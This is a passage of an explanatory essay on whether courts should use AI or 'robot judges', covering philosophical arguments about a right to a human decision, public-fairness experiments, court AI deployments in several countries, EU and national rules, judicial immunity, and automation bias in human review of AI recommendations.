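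Her second argument is about the people who hand over their decisions. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility". A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a particular person has reason to ask whether it is a good law, and a society that automated its sentencing would lose these chances to question its laws. Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the dignity of the judiciary*, also look beyond the accused, to the dignity of the judge's role.

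These may be good reasons to keep human judges, but they do not give the tenant a right to one. She could waive a right of her own in return for a quicker ruling, but not everyone else's interest in staying responsible for the law.

Susienka concludes that there is a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which.

### Freedom from other people's wills

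The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. One reason for doubt is how human judges have behaved. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) quote Huq's remark that judicial discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". A right to a human judge does not guarantee a good one, and it may be of little use to a defendant whom a prejudiced judge sends to prison.

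Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, go further and argue that automation can make people freer. They start from the neo-republican theory of freedom, whose leading defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this theory, a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes with him, because he still depends on the master's good will. Pettit calls this domination, and says it exists when an agent can intentionally and arbitrarily interfere with someone's choices. He suggests an "eyeball test" for its absence, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

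The rule of law reduces domination by making officials follow rules. But somebody has to apply the rules, and an official with discretion regains some power to dominate. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of police officers who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Pettit accepts such discretion under certain conditions, including that citizens can contest the decision and have good grounds to trust the official. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone who has been searched without consent will disagree.

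Supporters of robot judges argue that a machine has no will that people could be subject to. It has no moods, so a tenant gains nothing by sounding humble. They add that it applies the same rules in every courtroom, so people can plan their lives around those rules.

But someone still decides how the machine works, so it may just carry out that person's will. Sparks and Jayaram concede that this happens when a bank builds its own interests into a loan-approval program. They think a public system could avoid the problem if elected representatives introduced it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it gave weight only to factors everyone could accept. A company that trained one robot judge for every court, and retrained it whenever the company disliked the rulings, would not meet these conditions.

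The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke raises a different problem, which is that domination may not require a will. In her example, a mugger in a park could overpower men as well as women, but in a sexist society only the women are dominated, because the law would not protect them as well as it protects men. A court without human judges could dominate tenants in this way if the rules it applied gave landlords higher standing.

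The argument also works better for some machines than for others. Sparks and Jayaram want to replace discretion with rules, as when a camera tickets drivers who run red lights. But a language model that has to decide whether illness excuses a late defence exercises discretion, and its answer may depend on the order of the documents. The tenant would no longer be subject to the judge's moods, but might find the machine just as hard to predict. Sparks and Jayaram also accept that freedom and equality may depend partly on having valuable relationships with those in power, which would be a reason to keep some human discretion.

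### Would a robot that was a moral agent be enough?

Role-reversibility depends on what can happen to the judge, so moral agency alone would not satisfy it. Semler's unconscious robot might understand an eviction perfectly and be responsible for ordering it, but being evicted could not harm it. The robot would also have to be a moral patient, with a welfare of its own, and live under the same laws as the tenant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's joke about robot defendants suggests that they might accept a robot judge that met these conditions.

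Susienka's objection is harder to answer. She denies that AI can bear moral weight, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotions and a body that is vulnerable in the way ours are. Even if it could, she says, we would still have to ask whether to pass our responsibilities to an agent that lacks the obligations we have to one another. But many of the obligations she mentions come from roles. A judge owes a tenant a fair hearing because of her role in the case, and a robot moral agent in the same role would presumably owe the tenant one too. The robot might still lack shared vulnerability, and on this point Susienka is close to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson.

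A robot juror that could feel guilt would share the jury's moral burden. One that understood wrongdoing but felt nothing could be held responsible for its vote, but it would lack the capacity to be troubled by the verdict, which the argument from conscience seems to require.

For Sparks and Jayaram, moral agency would be a disadvantage in a robot judge. They recommend machines because machines have no will. A robot that decided for itself what the tenant deserved would have a will, and the tenant would again be in another agent's power. So the better a robot met Susienka's standard, the less reason they would have to prefer it to a human judge.

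### The human-AI fairness gap

Psychologists and lawyers have also studied what the public thinks. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 1,710 American adults each read about a man who is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. They described both humans and algorithms as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, 5,086 people read only the bail case.

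| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Outsiders can follow the decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

All these effects were statistically significant. The gap did not differ significantly between the cases, even though one involved ten years in prison and another a dispute about a camera.

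A hearing before the algorithm also helped about as much as a hearing before a human, although John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In the second experiment, the benefits of a hearing and an understandable decision add up to 0.582 points, almost exactly the size of the gap. Participants therefore saw an algorithm that offered both as no less fair than a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But the human judge would keep most or all of the advantage if both gave the tenant a hearing and a clear explanation. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach 2024), a study with 4,250 participants, also found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

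Chen and colleagues also estimated that beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a good opportunity to put his case for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not verify. If they are roughly right, people object to robot judges mainly because they expect worse decisions, and evidence of better decisions could change their minds.

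Some people may already prefer a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022) describes a study by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan of decisions about redistributing money. Participants accepted decisions that followed a principle of fairness, even one they did not share, but reacted strongly against decisions that followed none. The institute concludes that people might prefer algorithms even for moral decisions, as long as the algorithms apply fair principles consistently.

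### Punishment for real money

In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), participants could be penalised themselves, rather than just reading about John Smith. They played a game for money in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, four players received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every point contributed paid half a point to each of the four, so contributing cost the individual but benefited the group. Anyone who contributed less than the full 200 points faced a punishment, and could choose whether it came from a computer or from the fifth player.

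The game had three versions. In the first, the computer and the fifth player had to use the same table of penalties, under which someone who had contributed 100 points might lose another 95. The second had two tables, a mild one under which the same player would lose 95 points and a severe one under which they would lose 150. The fifth player chose between the tables, while the computer picked one at random. In the third, players knew only that they would lose some points.

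People who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. Players generally rated punishments from the computer and from the human as equally fair. But when the fifth player could choose between the tables and chose the mild one, players thought this fairer than a mild penalty from the computer. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002).

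This fits Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's view of mercy rather well. Players gave extra credit for leniency when someone chose it but could have been harsh. But the computer in this game chose the penalty at random, so the result doesn't show how players would have felt about a robot that considered their excuse and chose the mild penalty because of it.

People may also expect a machine to make fewer exceptions. In *Perceptions of Justice*, Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2025) found that participants expected AI judgements to deter people more than a human judge's would, although the difference was significant in only one of the two scenarios.

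The serious rule-breakers' choice is compatible with a right to a human judge, since people often waive rights they are glad to have. But it suggests that if the right belongs to the person judged, a court should sometimes let her waive it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reject even that, because a single defendant cannot give up democratic equality.

### A human who checks nothing

One compromise is to let an algorithm recommend a decision and a human make it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer et al., 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had the final say after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The human's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief (Hermstrüwer, 2026). Giving a human the final say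 closed the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal.

It closed the gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. These subgroup results are less certain than the main result. In the summary of an earlier version that Langenbach (2025) presented, with about 4,800 observations, the gap persisted among Black participants but was smaller than among white ones. Still, it would not be surprising if people who had less reason to trust human judges took less comfort from a judge's signature.

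Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. A judge who glances at a recommendation and signs it does not bear its moral weight, and Susienka doubts that judges would often override the machine. Role-reversibility is also missing, because the machine judged the tenant and only the human could change places with her. Sparks and Jayaram would object that an official who can overrule the machine whenever she likes has regained her discretion. On all these views the tenant gets very little from this arrangement, yet participants on the whole thought it as fair as a human court.

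Perceptions of fairness still matter in practice. Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so fewer people might comply with a court's rulings if it replaced its judges with robots. But perceptions cannot show whether the tenant has a right to a human judge, or whether a court has respected that right. In their 2022 article, Chen and colleagues accept that people may believe a robot judge is fair when it isn't. A government could exploit this by holding long hearings that never change the outcome, or by giving reassuring but false explanations.

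People may also distrust an algorithm only because they underestimate its accuracy, and such distrust is not evidence that the algorithm wrongs anyone. Contentment doesn't prove that nothing is wrong either, since the slave in Pettit's example of the kind master might be perfectly happy with him.

Whether participants approve of a brief review may also depend on what they imagine the judge does in that time. Researchers could tell them that the judge spends forty seconds on each file and has changed none of the last thousand recommendations, then ask whether the tenant had a human judge at all.

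## What have courts handed to machines, and who answers for the outcome?

By late 2026, many judges were using AI to summarise files, find precedents and draft text, but courts had let machines make very few binding decisions. In Saxena (2026), *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, the law professor Harry Surden says that more than 60% of US federal judges have used AI at least once. That use could range from checking grammar to drafting a ruling. Whether a court has a robot judge depends on whether its software assists, recommends or decides.

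### Software that assists

Some English judges use AI to remove names and other identifying details from judgments. Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, says in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) that the judge first writes the judgment in the normal way. The AI then suggests changes, which the judge can accept or ignore.

Drafting tools come closer to the decision. The local court in Frankfurt, which receives thousands of similar claims from air passengers over late or cancelled flights, has tested a system called Frauke. It picks out details such as flight number and length of delay, and offers the judge suitable passages from earlier judgments. In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, announced a system to draft criminal judgments in cases of drink-driving or helping fraudsters. If such a draft includes a penalty, the system is also recommending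 an outcome.

Even AI help with drafting can lead to serious errors if nobody checks it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) describes two US judges who withdrew rulings containing invented citations. An intern used ChatGPT for one ruling, against the judge's rules. For the other, a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity, and the court published the draft before anyone reviewed it.

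The second ruling temporarily blocked a Mississippi statute that restricted teaching about diversity. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), it also misidentified the parties and quoted legislation that did not exist. The judge called the errors clerical. In October 2026 a federal appeals court disagreed, cancelled the later injunction against the statute and sent the case to a different judge. The people challenging the statute therefore lost their injunction, though they might have lost it anyway, because the appeals court also thought the judge had misapplied the law.

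### Software that recommends

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, offers an AI arbitrator. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, describes it in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (Vos, 2026) as a service for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone and involve a limited sum. The AI assesses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then reviews its reasoning and result. Vos sees no objection in principle if competent businesses agree to this.

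He also says that China keeps a human in the loop when it uses AI in criminal sentencing, but he doubts that such checks will stay meaningful for long. If a judge has 1,000 recommendations to review, he expects pressure of time and money to lead her to approve them. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, at ten minutes each, but just over 11 hours at forty seconds each.

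### Software that decides

The most famous robot judge, Estonia's, never existed. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was planning one for small claims of up to €7,000, and newspapers around the world repeated the story. Estonia's Ministry of Justice issued a correction in 2022, saying it had no such project and no ambition to start one. Estonia does have a partly automated procedure for undisputed debts. The creditor files a claim electronically, software handles much of the routine processing, and a court official orders the debtor to pay. If the debtor objects, the procedure ends and the creditor has to pursue the claim in the ordinary way.

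A less famous English system goes further. In some debt claims, software now automatically applies a formula that officials once applied themselves, which sets how much the debtor must pay in each instalment. In Duncan (2024), *AI ‘can be a force for good’, says top judge*, Birss says that anyone unhappy with the order can apply to a judge, and that as far as he knows the system has caused no difficulty. If the debtor does nothing, the order stands. That makes the software a very limited kind of robot judge, although applying the formula requires no moral understanding.

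| System | What the machine does | Who makes the result final | How a party can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt air-passenger claims | Finds details and offers passages of text | The judge | Ordinary appeal, if the claim qualifies |
| Taiwan's draft judgments | Drafts the judgment | The judge | Ordinary criminal appeal |
| Estonian payment orders | Handles routine steps | A court official | Object, which ends the procedure |
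| AI arbitrator | Assesses the claims and drafts the award | A human arbitrator | Limited grounds, such as public policy |
| English payment plans | Calculates the instalments | Nobody, unless a party objects | Apply to a judge |

The AI arbitrator offers the loser the least protection, since courts do not normally overturn an arbitration award just because it is wrong. The parties accept this when they agree to arbitrate, but a tenant facing eviction has usually made no such agreement.

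### Rules that reserve decisions to people

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it helps courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems effectively. According to the Act's introductory text, AI may support judges but must not replace them, and a human must make the final decision. AI used for purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, is not classed as high-risk. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

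Vos points out that Article 14 does not ban machines from advising judges. A court could comply with it and still have a machine write the first draft of every ruling.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents or where a national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a machine's recommendation to a court might count as the decision if judges almost always follow it, even if a judge signs each ruling.

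A stricter Italian law from 2025 leaves interpreting the law, assessing evidence and deciding cases to the judge. UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge’s dialogue with AI* reports that a judge in the Sardinian town of Oristano accidentally left part of a chatbot's reply in a ruling, in which the chatbot offered to word a paragraph in the style of a judgment. The losing company appealed, but the appeal court upheld the ruling because traces of a chatbot conversation did not prove that the judge had let the chatbot decide. The company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court.

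The judiciary in England and Wales adopted a similar position in October 2026. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that AI must not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. This rule may not cover the payment-plan software, because a fixed formula is arguably not AI.

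Brazil, where courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, has more detailed rules. Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, explains that judges must complete training before they use AI. They may use a commercial language model, but are then personally and entirely responsible for the decision and the information in it. The rules impose no equivalent liability for tools that the courts provide. This encourages judges to use the courts' tools, but makes it less clear who should answer if one misleads them.

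### Vos, Sales and Sumption

Senior British judges disagree about whether courts should go further. In an April speech, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) described assessing damages for personal injury as largely "a mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once a machine has access to all the relevant recent rulings. He expects people to accept such machine decisions because they will be quicker and cheaper. He would keep human judges for final appeals about basic rights and for developing the law.

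Injury damages are a plausible place for courts to start using machines, because earlier awards provide plenty of guidance. But the calculation becomes mechanical only after someone has decided whether the claimant is exaggerating her pain and whether she will ever work again.

Vos insists that courts must not impose machine-made decisions on people without their fully informed consent, and that Parliament would have to change the law first. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he thinks an AI could probably never be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree.

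The Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия* quotes a November 2026 speech in which Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, said that courts might eventually accept automated rulings in low-value civil disputes, particularly where the parties agree. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026) reports him noting that people can already waive some of their rights to a fair trial if they do so voluntarily and are properly informed.

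Sales also suggested that AI could make the first decision in specialist fields such as planning and welfare, with a human court able to review it. European human rights law already allows officials to make some decisions of this kind if courts supervise them properly. This model could apply to people who never agreed to it, so it seems to go further than Vos would. Sales described serious criminal cases as "plainly a very different matter".

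Consent may protect people less than it appears to. Suppose a court offers the tenant a machine's ruling today or a human hearing in a year. If she cannot bear a year of uncertainty, she may choose the machine without wanting to. Vos himself predicts that people will soon agree automatically because machines will be much faster. A court that relied on consent would therefore have to keep the wait for a human judge reasonably short.

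Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, opposes replacing judges with AI at all. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026) summarises an article he wrote in June, several months before Sales's speech. He welcomes AI for managing the huge numbers of documents in complex fraud cases. But he thinks judges need to empathise with people's hopes and failings, and that their moral and emotional responses are an important part of judging. He also predicts that people will be less willing to accept losing if the decision seems to come from a machine.

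Sumption's first point is stronger in some cases than others. Empathy may help a judge understand why a frightened tenant ignored a letter from the court, but it has little to do with how many instalments a debtor needs. It can also mislead, as when sympathy for a defendant influenced federal judges in the war crimes experiment. Sumption's prediction about acceptance is partly empirical, and people's views may change as they get used to machine decisions.

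Briggs, another Supreme Court judge, thinks judges should not settle this themselves. He calls it a "democratic question" because the public uses the courts and pays for them. He guesses that most people would let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle, but would want a human judge if they might lose their liberty, their home or contact with their children. On that view, the tenant should have a human judge even if she owes very little rent, because she could lose her home.

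### The judge who kept her immunity

In August 2026, a US federal court considered what happens if a judge lets AI decide. T. Matthew Phillips had sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada state judge who handled his divorce. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Phillips suspected her of using AI because she had rejected five of his motions for lacking a required heading. Phillips said that the heading was there but not in capital letters, and that a person who had read the motions would have noticed it. This is weak evidence, because a hurried human or a simple word search could make the same mistake.

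US judges generally cannot be sued for damages over their rulings, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. The two exceptions are acts that are not judicial and acts done with no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both applied, because a judge who hands over the whole decision is not judging.

The court disagreed in *Phillips v. Parlade*. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI* (Berman, 2026) quotes the main passages. To decide whether an act is judicial, the court considered whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before her, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with her in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, this ruling concerned Phillips's own case, and he did not claim that anything had happened outside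 chambers. He also cited no authority showing that using AI deprived Parlade of jurisdiction. The court therefore dismissed the claim permanently.

The court held only that Parlade would be immune from this lawsuit even if Phillips's allegation were true. It did not find that she had used AI or rule that judges may delegate their decisions to it. As Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out, litigants can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint.

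The immunity test depends on what kind of act the judge performed, not on how she reached her conclusion. That makes sense if the aim is to stop losing parties from suing judges, since almost any of them could allege that the judge had not really thought about the case. But it leaves much of the accountability to appeals and discipline, and an appeal court can correct a wrong ruling without finding out whether a human made it. The Italian appeal court did consider who had made the decision, but it needed more evidence than a stray piece of chatbot text to conclude that the judge had not made it.

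### Automation bias and loss of skill

Sales warned that automation bias, or accepting a machine's answer unchecked, becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more reliable. If a machine is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000, a judge who checks carefully will usually find no error and may reasonably come to feel that checking wastes her time. If she then stops checking, she will miss the 20 errors.

Much of the best evidence on how people respond to automated advice comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were also misled, though less often,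 and their accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

Judges might do better than doctors, because lawyers for each side can point out mistakes. They might do worse, because a doctor may eventually learn that she missed a tumour, while a judge who wrongly refuses an extension may never find out. The withdrawn American rulings show that courts sometimes publish AI errors, but they are not clear evidence of automation bias, because at least one of the drafts had not gone through the judge's usual review.

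People may also lose the skills they need to check a machine. Hilborne quotes Sales's warning that judges' critical faculties "will atrophy" if machines do their research, analysis and writing. Courts would then require humans to check AI rulings while removing the training they need to do so. Briggs similarly asks how judges would develop or even maintain their skills if they only reviewed drafts.

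There is some evidence in medicine, too, that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth is also quite different from weighing a tenant's excuse, but legal judgement probably needs practice too.

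Sales suggests training some lawyers without AI so that they can supervise it later. In Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), he describes how a young lawyer reads 50 cases and gradually learns which ones matter. Judges could also keep in practice by deciding some of their cases without AI.

### More than a signature

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A judge might have all these abilities and still approve everything because she has three minutes for each file or because her superiors complain when she slows down. She also needs the whole file, enough time to read it, and the freedom to disagree without having to justify every delay.

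It would help if she reached at least a provisional view before seeing the recommendation, because otherwise she may end up looking for reasons to agree with the machine. In the tenant's case, she would read the hospital's letter and the landlord's objections, decide whether she was inclined to grant the extension, and only then read the draft. This would save her little time, but that is true of any real check on a discretionary ruling.

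A court could save time by reviewing only a sample of the machine's rulings. This would help it estimate how often the machine fails, but most of the wrong rulings would stand unless people appealed. If the machine gets 20 rulings in 1,000 wrong and a judge carefully reviews a random 50, she will find one of the mistakes on average, leaving about 19 people with wrong rulings.

Courts should also check the judges who oversee the machine. If judges rarely disagree with it, its recommendations may be excellent, or the judges may not be reading the files. To tell the difference, a court could occasionally give judges a test file with a recommendation it knows to be wrong and see how many notice. It would have to remove these files before anyone issued a ruling.

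The parties also need to know when a judge uses AI, or they cannot ask whether the judge checked the output. Briggs calls for complete transparency about how far AI assists or replaces judges. Brazil lets judges choose whether to mention AI in their rulings, but the courts' internal system must record its use. The company in Sardinia apparently found out because the judge forgot to delete the chatbot's reply.
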